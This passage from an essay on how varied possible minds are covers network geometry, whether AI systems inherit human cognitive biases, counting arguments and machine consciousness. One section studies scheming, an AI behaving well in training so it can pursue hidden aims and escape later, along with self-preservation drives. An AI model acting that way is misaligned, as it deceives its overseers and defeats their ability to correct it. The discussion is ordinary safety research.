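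w = w₀ + Pz

Here w₀ is the list of 28.5 million starting weights, P holds the 40 directions, and z is the list of 40 numbers that training can adjust. Changing one number in z can shift millions of weights.

Restricted training did better than the saved copies. The network had reached only 59.90 percent accuracy when the team stopped saving copies, about ten points below what it later achieved with 40 variables. The few directions used must therefore have captured something useful about where training was heading. Merely containing the saved copies would be unremarkable, because any 100 points fit in a space of at most 99 dimensions.

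They also depended on that first run. In a test with a smaller network, earlier researchers had reached 58 percent accuracy with 7,982 random directions, or 70 percent when they kept drawing new ones. Li and colleagues reached 85 percent with 15 directions taken from a previous run. A few directions are enough only after much of the training has been done, because that training shows which ones to use.

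This limits how far the result supports Pope's argument. The experiment measures how many directions one network needs from one starting point. Another network, with different starting weights or different data, would get its own 40 directions, and the paper doesn't establish that the two sets would lie near each other. Many networks could each stay within a thin slice of the space even if those slices were far apart.

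Networks within one slice can still differ greatly. The same 40-dimensional slice contains both the untrained network, which does no better than chance, and the trained one, which gets 70 percent of the images right. Pope acknowledges that ordinary training is much less restrictive than this technique, but he still expects ordinarily trained networks to vary in very few directions compared with the full space. He may well be right, but neither paper measures this for the systems he has in mind.

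### The same car in different paint

In the interview, Yudkowsky also compared people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine but different paint. One reader used this to argue that Pope's geometry doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's view. Suppose that minds vary in 40 independent ways, but people differ from one another in only three of them, much as three numbers specify a paint color. Then humans would occupy a tiny patch of the region, even though its intrinsic dimension was only 40.

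Pope answered that the architecture and the training algorithm contribute little information to a mind compared with the data. If so, a system that learns from human data can come close to people in values and behavior without copying every quirk of the brain. He granted that what language models learn from still differs hugely from what shapes a brain, and he was surprised that training on text had worked as well as it had.

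Another reader doubted that data matter so much, because a genius and an ordinary person have much the same sensory experience early in life. The difference between two people may be too small to refute a claim about minds in general, but this difference in ability matters a great deal, and the data don't obviously explain it.

The disagreement is therefore about which features of a mind come from its data and which come from the machinery that learns. A model could pick up people's habits of judgment from text if those habits come mostly from data. But if they depend on the 37 things that all humans share because of how brains work, Pope's argument gives less reason to expect them in a machine.

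### What engineers will find

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on mind design space had earlier made a simpler case for looking at a smaller set of minds. The reader wrote that the number of possible AIs may be practically boundless, but that some tens of thousands of researchers and their colleagues will produce only a finite number in the near term. Those are the ones that matter to anyone who wants to know what AI will be like.

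The objection is sound, but it doesn't imply that the designs will be similar. The same reader said that the few designs people find might be spread across a large part of the space, and knew of no compelling argument about how much they would overlap with minds that evolution could produce. Pope's premises about learning processes and data can serve as one.

Someone else in that discussion pointed out that engineers aim at a particular design, and may miss it slightly, rather than picking one at random. A kind of mind that takes up a negligible fraction of the design space can therefore be quite likely if it is close to something people are trying to build. This counts against using the size of the space to predict whether AI will be strange or familiar.

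The argument is also limited to the near term. A reader of Pope accepted much of his case for systems built along current lines, but noted that it leaves out systems designed by machines smarter than people. Such machines might find learning processes that human researchers have missed, which would expand the region of minds that can be built.

### Training since 2023

The systems Pope described learned mostly by predicting text, with a little reinforcement learning at the end. Since then, developers have added much more reinforcement learning and more text written by models.

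Pope's claim about learning processes has held up fairly well. Most current language models are still transformers that begin by predicting text. In the Olmo 3 project, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only about a sixth of the training time, though companies that publish less may divide their training differently. One item on his list of alternatives, having models rewrite their own training data, has held up less well, because synthetic text is now part of the corpus that Anthropic describes for Claude Opus 5. Pope had already made an exception for one such method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which combines reinforcement learning with training data that the model revises.

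More reinforcement learning weakens the tie to human text. Pope discussed AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games. It could do so because a computer can play as many games as needed and score each one exactly. He argued that scientific research has no such scoring rule, so human examples are much harder to replace there. Automatic checks on code and mathematics now provide something like Go's scoring rule for part of what language models do. These checks can reward a program that runs correctly, even if no person would have written it that way.

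Training is limited in how far it can push a model away from human methods, because it can reward only answers the model produces. A model trained on trillions of words of human text will usually start with approaches people have used, and departures from them have to build up from there. When the reward comes from human preferences, it pulls the model toward answers people approve of, which may differ from the answers people would give.

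More reinforcement learning could make the way a system learns more human while making what it learns less so. Pope thought the brain uses reward throughout learning, and he welcomed an experiment that used human feedback throughout pretraining because it made the system's learning process more like the brain's. He noted that the method was technically still text prediction, with a reward score as part of the input.

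Model-written text weakens Pope's premise that usable data come mostly from people, but only partly, because the models that write it learned from human text and reproduce much of its content. The text also contains those models' own quirks, and developers change it further when they filter it for correct answers. They can in principle generate data of almost any kind, which widens the range of minds they could train. But if many of them train on outputs from one another's models, as in distillation, their systems will tend to become more alike.

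So Pope could be right that buildable minds are few but wrong that they resemble people. If developers use the same coding and mathematics problems and borrow from the same models, the range of minds they build could shrink while those minds become less like ours.

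## Why a learning system might share human biases

Participants in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments anchored on irrelevant numbers. A machine that does the same might have picked up the habit from human writing, or developed it on its own because it too has to stop thinking at some point and give an answer. Anchoring may instead depend on something peculiar to people, in which case there would be no reason to expect it in a machine. These explanations imply different things about which biases machines will have and what would remove them.

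### Copying people

Cannell's explanation is imitation. In 2023 he attacked the idea of a vast space of alien minds by asking readers to imagine some mysterious neural networks that nobody can open. All anyone has is a rough idea of their architecture and many examples of what went into them and what came out. An engineer can still copy such networks, at least in part, by distillation. Cannell thinks that the developers of language models are doing this to people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

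1. A network that trains on the inputs and outputs of other networks learns to imitate them, even if nobody can see inside the originals.
2. Human brains are neural networks, and the internet holds an enormous number of their outputs, along with some of the inputs that prompted them.
3. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict those outputs.
4. So pretraining is a partial distillation of human minds.
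5. A copy picks up the quirks and limitations of the original along with its abilities.
6. So language models will by default think somewhat as people do, biases included, however many other minds are possible.

Cannell considers the range of possible minds irrelevant when a learning system is copying human ones.

The way models learn to predict text supports the fifth step. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the words that actually came next. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who write an answer to some question make the same mistake, and the other 40 percent get it right. The average penalty is

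penalty = −0.6 ln q(wrong) − 0.4 ln q(right)

where q is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of about 1.42. One that reproduces the human split has a penalty of about 0.67, the lowest possible. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to learn the mistake as well as the truth, and to learn the contexts in which people make it.

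The second step is weaker for some biases than for others, because published text is a poor record of spontaneous judgment. Someone who writes down the percentage of United Nations members that are African has probably looked it up, and few writers have just seen a random number that could anchor their estimate. The internet probably contains far more examples of errors that survive into finished writing, such as one-sided arguments.

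Cannell's evidence was that language models could write poems and code but struggled with multiplication, and that they were susceptible to flattery and to priming, in which an earlier word or idea influences a later response. Multiplication is an odd example of imitation, since most of the multiplication results that people publish are correct. People find long multiplication hard because they can hold only a few digits in mind. A model may have found it hard because it does limited computation before each word. If so, the shared weakness came from loosely similar limits rather than copying.

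One reader objected to the fourth step. Human thoughts cause some of the text on the internet, so modeling those thoughts is one way to predict the text, but there may be others. Another reader pointed to odd strings of characters that trigger bizarre responses in language models, unlike anything a person would write. A distilled system can evidently have its own quirks as well as those it copied. Cannell's argument also covers only systems that learn from people, which excludes AlphaGo Zero because it learned Go without human games.

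### Stopping early

A machine that had never processed a word of human writing might still anchor, if anchoring is a sensible way to save time. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a particular brain as the one that maximizes

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

among all the heuristics that the brain can run. Here u(result) is the value of the judgment or decision that comes out, and the cost covers the time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else. People don't have to work this out for themselves each time. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, learning and childhood development have already found a good method for most decisions.

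An invented example shows why the best method can leave a bias. Suppose that a first guess is 40 units too low, that each step of thought keeps 80 percent of the remaining error, and that each step costs as much as one unit of error. After n steps,

total cost = 40 × 0.8ⁿ + n

| Steps of thought | Error left | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 5 | 18.1 |
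| 10 | 4.3 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 15 | 16.4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

The tenth step removes 1.07 units of error, just enough to justify the effort. An eleventh would remove only 0.86, which is too little, so it is best to stop after ten, when the guess is still 4.3 units too low. Someone who began 40 units too high would stop 4.3 units too high. An experimenter comparing the two people would find a gap of 8.6 units and call it anchoring, although neither would have gained by thinking longer.

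If the penalty for each step is only 0.1, the total is lowest at 20 steps, with about 0.5 units of error left. A machine with a tenth of the penalty per step would therefore take twice as many steps and have about a ninth of the bias.

The example assumes that a person knows the size of the starting error, but someone who also knew its direction could just correct the guess. In practice, people have to decide how long to think based on how far off their first guesses usually are. If they always take ten steps, about 11 percent of the starting error remains, so a guess that began 80 units off would end 8.6 units off. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) reviews experiments that fit this result. In those experiments, the bias grows with the distance between the anchor and the truth, although more slowly once the anchor becomes unrealistic.

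In the theory, the mind repeatedly proposes a change to its current estimate, then accepts or rejects the change at random, with odds that favor more plausible estimates. After enough steps, the estimates follow the distribution given by probability theory, wherever they started. Before that, in a period that statisticians call burn-in, they are still biased toward the starting value. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, found that decisions can be reasonably accurate long before this period ends. A reasoner with other uses for its time may therefore be right to stop while some bias remains.

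Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust more when it pays to. Their participants saw a timetable and ten past departures, then predicted when a commuter would catch a bus. In some rounds each second of thought cost 30 points, and in some rounds each unit of error cost 10. The team estimated how far the 24 participants in the analysis moved from their starting point toward the correct answer:

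| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both prices had the predicted effect. Charging for time reduced the average adjustment from 50.7 to 31.0 percent, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6 to 50.1 percent. But even when time was free and errors were expensive, people covered little more than half the distance. Part of this shortfall probably reflects the randomness of the correct departure times rather than anchoring, since even a careful guesser would have stayed near the typical delay. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because the buses were about equally unpredictable in all of them. In a second experiment, the team supplied the starting points, and the two costs again had the predicted effects.

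Tversky and Kahneman's payoffs for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring, which looks like a problem for this theory. Lieder cites later experiments by Simmons and colleagues, in which incentives increased adjustment only if people knew which way to adjust. Extra effort doesn't much help someone who doesn't know whether 65 percent is too high or too low. Lieder also notes that the anchor is often a useful clue in everyday life. A person who asks whether a house costs more or less than $400,000 usually has some reason for choosing that number.

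A machine can arrive at a human shortcut without imitating people's choices. People's behavior alone can't show this, but Lieder and Griffiths describe a result that does. It comes from a computer method that derives heuristics from a mathematical description of a task, the operations available and the resources each one uses. The task was to choose between bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until someone clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the method found a strategy that researchers hadn't known about, which is to check what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and take the first one that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this strategy too, in the kinds of problem where it works best.

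The fit isn't always this close. In planning problems, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but they agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time. Lieder and Griffiths accept that when many methods do almost equally well, adaptation need not settle on the best one. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects machines to share human biases, because two learners with identical limits may choose different methods and make different errors.

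The best shortcut also depends on which operations are easy for the system. Lieder and Griffiths assume that people can count and remember but can't directly apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities. A computer can multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 8 exactly in a fraction of a second, so it doesn't need to extrapolate from the first few steps, as Tversky and Kahneman's high school students had to.

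Theorists can also explain almost any error by inventing a limit to fit it. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this danger and want researchers to measure people's limits independently. Limits are easier to study in machines, because an engineer can set the amount of computation and see whether the bias changes.

### Too little data

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses all the information, even if thinking took no effort. They therefore reject the idea that people use heuristics only to save effort.

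Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose that someone wants to know which of two cities has more people, and remembers a few facts about each, such as whether it has a major-league soccer team. The rule considers these cues in order of validity, which is

validity = correct inferences from the cue / possible inferences from the cue

If both cities have a team, or neither does, the rule moves on to the next cue. At the first cue that favors one city, it chooses that city without using the remaining cues.

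Across 20 data sets, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight, used 7.7. Regression fit the training data more closely, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately. On the city problem, take-the-best also predicted better than a small neural network and several other learning algorithms at every sample size tested.

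The explanation is the same as for Griffiths's curves, where a very flexible algorithm did worse because it fitted the noise. Take-the-best avoids this by ignoring how cues depend on one another. With few observations, estimating those dependencies can add more error than it removes.

So a machine with few observations might do well to use such shortcuts however fast its processors are, and only more data would remove the reason for them. A language model has a lot of data about common subjects but very little about a new user's tastes, so it might benefit from using simple rules for those tastes and complicated ones for the subjects.

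Some shortcuts turn up in very different brains. A baseball outfielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that dogs keep a constant optical angle when they chase a Frisbee, and dragonflies do the same with prey. The method seems to suit the task, though all three animals are products of evolution.

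These findings support a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*, might suggest. In one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's artificial environments, a version of take-the-best that accounted for dependencies between cues predicted more accurately than the standard version. Their argument also explains why a mind might ignore useful information, but not why an irrelevant number from a wheel of fortune would influence it. They consider "anchoring" a vague label used in place of proper models of how people decide.

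### Limits that machines lack

Griffiths, who helped develop the theory of resource rationality, has also used it to explain why machines need not think like people. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he attributes the character of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. A person has less than a million hours to learn, has one brain of fixed capacity, and can't copy its contents into anyone else's.

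Machines can avoid all these limits. Griffiths calculates that the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. At the same rate, the 5.5 trillion tokens in the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining would take almost 70,000 years. Developers can also add processors or copy what one system has learned directly into another.

A system without these limits can solve problems in ways that would be useless to a person. For example, a computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest path in a huge table. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves, but a person can learn these methods from a short booklet. They break the problem into subgoals, such as completing one side first, which a machine with the table doesn't need. Griffiths gives the same explanation for why expert Go players find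 some AI systems' moves alien. The program chooses a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning many turns later, and the move may serve no intermediate goal that a person could recognize.

These examples are about methods more than mistakes. But Griffiths also says that limited computation forces people to use heuristics that produce errors, so a machine with much more computation would have less need for those heuristics.

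His argument allows for shared biases, because some machines have human limits. He expects that a space probe that has to act alone, on little power and with a slow connection to Earth, would resemble people in some ways. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, but they may still have to answer a waiting user quickly or learn a new task from a few examples. They could also copy a shortcut from human writing even if they don't need it, which the argument from limits doesn't address.

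Evolutionary psychologists give a different reason to doubt that machines will inherit human biases. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides popularized the view that the mind is a collection of specialized mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. Some biases may then be adaptations to problems where one kind of error does much more harm than another. Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom does 1,000 times as much harm as eating a safe one does good. The best policy is to refuse any mushroom whose chance of being poisonous is above about 0.1 percent, so a well-adapted forager would turn down many safe ones. A computer has no evolutionary history to give it this caution, but it could learn the same behavior from human advice about mushrooms, or from training that penalized errors in the same proportions.

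Cannell thinks the evidence had ruled out this picture of specialized mechanisms by 2015, and that the brain relies mainly on one general way of learning. If he is right, more of people's biases may come from experience, and some of that experience is in the text that models learn from. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, the text would record what the mechanisms do but would not contain the mechanisms.

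### How to tell the explanations apart

Studying current language models doesn't distinguish well between these explanations, because the models learn from human text and also have limited computation. Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. The table shows what to expect if a human bias had only one source.

| Source of the bias | Without human data | With more computation | On a different task |
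|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The bias disappears | It stays, or becomes more like people's | It appears where human writing contains it |
| Scarce computation | It can still appear | It shrinks | It changes with the costs of time and error |
| Scarce data | It can still appear | It stays until more observations arrive | It helps in some environments and causes errors in others |
| Limits specific to people | It doesn't appear | Machines move further from human methods | It can appear where a task imposes human limits |
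| Evolved mechanisms | It doesn't appear, unless training recreates the same pressures | More computation alone doesn't produce it | A copy learned from text may fail on unfamiliar problems |

A model's biases can come from several sources. It might copy one bias from text and develop another because it has to answer quickly, so a result about anchoring wouldn't necessarily apply to overconfidence.

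All of these accounts concern what machines will tend to do. The claim that every intelligent machine *must* inherit human biases is much stronger, and by Yudkowsky's rule one counterexample defeats it. An engineer could easily design one for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. A machine that commits to an estimate before anyone spins the wheel can't anchor on the result, however intelligent it is and whatever other biases it has.

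A counterexample is much weaker evidence against the claim that machines will *tend* to inherit human biases, just as one healthy 95-year-old smoker doesn't show that smoking is harmless. Cannell makes this kind of claim when he calls distillation the default outcome. To test it, researchers would have to measure how often a bias appears across many systems, and compare models that learned from human text with similar ones that didn't.

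The imitation and scarce-computation explanations lead to the most clearly opposed predictions when a system gets more computing power, but the effect depends on how the system uses that power. A larger model can usually predict human text better, including its errors, so a bias learned by imitation could become more human as models grow. A bias caused by stopping a computation early should shrink when the same model gets more time to think. Developers can change a model's size and thinking time separately, so the same bias could grow as the model gets larger and shrink as it gets more time to think.

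## What can be inferred from the size of the space

Many arguments about machines start from the premise that the range of possible minds is enormous. Writers have concluded from it that the label "AI" can't be used to predict how a system will behave, that a machine is unlikely to have human motives, that no drive is common to all minds, that most possible minds are smarter than people, and that resemblance to humans is a poor guide to consciousness. The size of the space is fairly good support for claims about what could exist, but it isn't enough to support claims about what to expect.

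### From a count to a probability

There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits, and only one of them is all zeros. The chance of getting that string depends on what produces it, so it need not be one in 1,048,576.

| What produces the string | Chance of all zeros |
|---|---|
| Twenty separate flips of a fair coin | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| One flip of a fair coin, copied 20 times | 1 in 2 |
| Twenty separate flips of a coin that gives 0 with probability 0.99 | about 0.82 |

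The space of strings is the same in every row. For minds, the chance of getting a design with some property X is

P(X) = Σ p(d)

where the sum runs over the designs that have X, and p(d) is the chance that the process yields design d. If p(d) is the same for every design, the sum is just the number of designs with X divided by the total. Otherwise the count can be wildly misleading, as in the second row.

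The principle of indifference is to treat every possibility as equally likely when one knows nothing about the process. Its main difficulty is that there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a chord of the circle is drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one picks the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a point at random along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk.

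Each method spreads probability evenly over something. One could also spread it evenly over programs, network weights or goals, and there is no reason to expect all of these to give the same answer.

One reader of that essay objected that goals friendly to people fill a tiny part of almost any such space, unless someone deliberately adds information favoring them. The author replied that this only counts possibilities. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would presumably produce legs, yet it's not hard to find a selection process that consistently produces them. The author still accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers train systems.

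### Possible minds and universal claims

The breadth of the space is most useful against claims that begin with "every" or "no". By Yudkowsky's rule, a single design is enough to refute a claim about all minds. If someone says that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind, a consistent design for one that is unkind refutes the claim, even if nobody would ever build it.

A single design that violates a claim about all possible minds refutes it, and the number of other designs adds little to the refutation. A large space makes it plausible that such a design exists, but being sure requires describing one or proving that there is one.

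The claim that no drive is common to all minds holds up reasonably well as a claim about which minds are possible. For example, a machine whose only goal is to be off by noon has no reason to preserve itself past noon. Self-preservation is one of four drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed for AI systems, along with efficiency, acquisition and creativity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the weaker claim that many intelligent agents will share a fairly small number of intermediate aims, because those aims help with so many different final goals. This thesis allows for exceptions such as the noon machine.

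Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis also shows why a wide range of goals need not mean a wide range of behavior. A surgeon, a smuggler and a nun raising funds for a roof want different things, but all would find money useful. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges points out that people who accept instrumental convergence already accept that the space of minds has structure, and asks why they don't look for structure that would help avoid bad outcomes.

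The word "AI" usually refers to systems that exist or soon will, although its definition covers any artificial system that is intelligent enough and so leaves nearly everything else open. Similarly, the range of possible vehicles is vast, but someone who reads that a vehicle hit a lamppost in a village will think of a car or a van and will usually be right. Most current language models are transformers that learned from human text, so people can now infer a good deal from the word "AI" about the systems they are likely to meet, but much less about systems that might replace them.

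### Motives and intelligence

The argument about human motives often starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is a claim about possibility, and even Gyges finds it roughly correct. In 2013 Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a random ranking of outcomes) would do nothing that people find worthwhile. That is probably also true, but developers don't generate goals at random, so it leaves open what goals a trained system will have.

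Defenders of orthogonality reply that the thesis was only about which designs can exist. Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky and many of his readers rely on a stronger claim. The main evidence is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained. Gyges argues that the phrase makes sense only if one imagines something like a random draw from a huge space. This reading seems too narrow. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply that is just as critical of the book, says that Yudkowsky and Soares support their view with an analogy to evolution. Good or not, the analogy is at least an attempt to explain how the selection works.

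Rarity alone doesn't put a goal out of reach. To single out a target that fills a fraction f of a space takes

log₂(1/f)

bits of information, so finding one string among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. One of Yudkowsky's statements of the argument uses a space of minds a million bits wide. Picking out a single string in that space takes a million bits, which fit in a 125-kilobyte file, and the text that language models learn from is more than a million times larger.

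However, the text has to contain the right information. If two motives lead to the same behavior in every training example, more such examples won't help the learner distinguish them, and which motive it learns depends on its inductive bias. This is a serious reason to worry about a machine's motives, but it comes from how training works and would apply even if only two motives were possible.

The same applies to cognitive biases. Human patterns of error are surely a tiny fraction of all possible ones, but that doesn't make them improbable in a system that learned by predicting what people write.

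In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) make the boldest claim about intelligence, that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours. They equate possible minds with possible cognitive algorithms and note that human minds can perform only a limited number of these. Yampolskiy and a colleague had earlier called this conclusion another Copernican revolution, after the discovery that the Earth is not at the center of the universe.

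It doesn't follow that most possible minds are more intelligent than humans. A person can't run the algorithm that a bat uses to find a moth by its echo, but this doesn't make the bat more intelligent than the person. More seriously, Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds adds ever longer delays to a single design, and it works just as well if that design is no cleverer than a mouse. There are therefore infinitely many minds below the human level. There may also be infinitely many above it. In that case, "most" has no definite meaning until someone chooses an order or a weighting, because neither group would run out if the minds were listed with a thousand below the human level for each one above it, or the reverse.

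Infinitely many minds cannot all be weighted equally, so any weighting has to favor some over others. Probabilities must add up to one, but these would add up to infinity if every mind had the same positive probability, and to zero if every mind had a probability of zero. A common weighting in theoretical work halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This puts most of the weight on the shortest programs that count as minds, which may well be not very intelligent.

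### The dispute over counting arguments

The fullest debate about this kind of reasoning concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, argued that a system needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward without scheming, but a very wide range of goals could lead it to earn high reward by scheming. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.

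Belrose and Pope (2024) answered the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that has learned its training examples could do almost anything on new ones, and only a few of those possibilities are correct. By the parody's count, there are "more" networks that memorize than generalize, so we should expect training to produce one that memorizes.

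One network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that agree with all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. The proportion of these functions that also get at least half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard software to calculate, but a rough upper bound is one in 10 to the power of 184 million. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, the network would almost certainly have got most of the remaining problems wrong, but it did generalize to problems it hadn't seen.

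Networks can learn solutions that fit their training data but fail on new examples, yet ordinary training avoids them even when they are close by. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for getting a separate set of examples wrong. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new examples. Many had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, ordinary training reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples, while the poisoned networks nearby stayed below 53 percent, where guessing would give 50.

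The parody shows that an outcome isn't likely just because there are more ways for it to occur. Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent. That estimate requires evidence that training disfavors schemers, which they offer only briefly. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically when it detects a subtle sign that it can escape.

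Some critics replied that the parody should count the programs or network weights that implement functions, not the functions themselves, each of which is a complete table of questions and answers. In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes described counting and simplicity as "two sides of the same coin". A shorter program leaves more bits free to take any value, so many more strings of a given length contain it. A rule for addition is much shorter than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers, so a count of programs predicts that learners will generalize.

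Byrnes thinks this corrected count still favors bad goals, because "the goal is helpfulness" takes more bits to write than "the goal is", which leaves whatever happens to come next in memory to serve as the goal. One reader asked what the counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. Belrose's side made a similar point about networks. They wouldn't call a calculation a counting argument if it uses the real distribution of starting weights, because it no longer relies on indifference. Some of this is a disagreement over terms. A defender of such arguments admitted that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to carry out the count.

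Another reply defended a weaker inference. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose they then hear that he played golf last week, although the town has far more movie theaters than golf courses. This shows that he doesn't choose his leisure at random, but not what he likes to eat. Likewise, that networks don't memorize shows that training doesn't select among them at random, but not whether it selects against schemers. A schemer could generalize well, since it pursues the same hidden goal in training and afterward.

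This seems right, but the count is only a starting point, and any real knowledge of training should quickly replace it. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues provides some of that knowledge. They trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the program learned to go right instead. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. An astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the program didn't learn any of them. The original failure was understandable, because training had settled on a simple rule that the data didn't exclude.

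Gyges explains that searches can succeed in spaces far too large to sample because working designs tend to resemble other working designs. Creationists overlook this when they argue that evolution could never find working proteins because they are such a tiny fraction of possible ones. The proteins behind red and green color vision are about 96 percent alike, so evolution could get one by modifying the other. Gyges thinks AI development works the same way, because new systems start from existing systems and from data that people mostly produced.

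The comparison makes sudden jumps to a random mind look very unlikely. It is less reassuring about the long run, because many small steps can lead far from the starting point, as they did when people evolved from single cells. Gyges also grants that a training objective with nothing human in its data would probably give a system few human-like values.

### Human-likeness and consciousness

The breadth of possible minds also matters for ethics. If the capacity for experience, and especially for suffering, gives a being moral status, then people need a way to tell which minds have that capacity. They usually judge by how much a being resembles them.

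In his 2016 essay *Conscious exotica*, Shanahan examined this habit by mapping beings according to how human-like their behavior is and their capacity for consciousness.

| | Behavior unlike a human's | Human-like behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity for consciousness** | "Conscious exotica", such as very strange aliens or AI systems | Humans, and perhaps human-like AI |
| **Little or none** | Inanimate objects, such as a brick | "Zombie" AI, which acts like a person but experiences nothing |

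Familiar animals lie roughly along the diagonal from the brick to the human, so human-likeness and consciousness appear to go together on Earth. In the other two corners, human-likeness would be a misleading guide to consciousness. Beyond the conscious exotica, which are conscious but very unlike humans, Shanahan places a "void of inscrutability" for beings so different from people that nobody could know, even in principle, whether they were conscious.

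Shanahan thinks the void is empty, meaning that no being has a consciousness that no possible encounter could reveal. *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, his overview of his work, traces this view to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which, as he reads it, recommends asking how people use words like "consciousness" instead of what consciousness is. People learn to use these words by dealing with other beings in a shared world. On this view, the word has no use where no encounter is possible, so there is no hidden fact about whether such a being is conscious. For a being that is very strange but could still be encountered, Shanahan suggests "engineering an encounter", or arranging conditions in which people could interact with it. He also proposes the Garland Test, named after the director of *Ex Machina*, in which the judge knows from the start that the candidate is a machine and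 has to decide whether it seems conscious all the same.

Many people will resist this. Shanahan himself describes the intuition that a creature either can suffer or can't, so consciousness can't be in the eye of the beholder the way beauty can. If that intuition is right, a being in the void could be in agony without anyone being able to find out, and its agony would matter morally just as much as if someone could.

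Shanahan's emphasis has shifted over the years. His *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) used the thought experiment of replacing a brain's neurons one at a time to criticize some supporters of integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness. Their position implies that even human-level AI can't be conscious if it runs on conventional computers. He did not reject the theory outright. In 2018 he suggested that consciousness has several aspects that occur together in humans but could occur separately in machines. A system might be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering. The map's vertical axis would then be too simple for ethical purposes, since two beings at the same height could deserve very different moral treatment.

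Language models are also hard to place on the horizontal axis, because they can talk like people while otherwise being very different from them. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) counts conversational agents as exotic because of what they are made of and how they work, even though they behave in human-like ways. Shanahan had earlier described them as playing roles drawn from the writing on the internet. The same model can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which makes it hard to say what the single subject of experience would be.

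Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) addresses that difficulty. According to Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds*, he asks whether any conception of consciousness could fit such disembodied agents and still survive philosophical scrutiny. Finding one would help explain a region of conscious exotica "at the very edge of the void of inscrutability". He works out what people would have to accept about selfhood if they talked about these systems as conscious, without claiming that they are.

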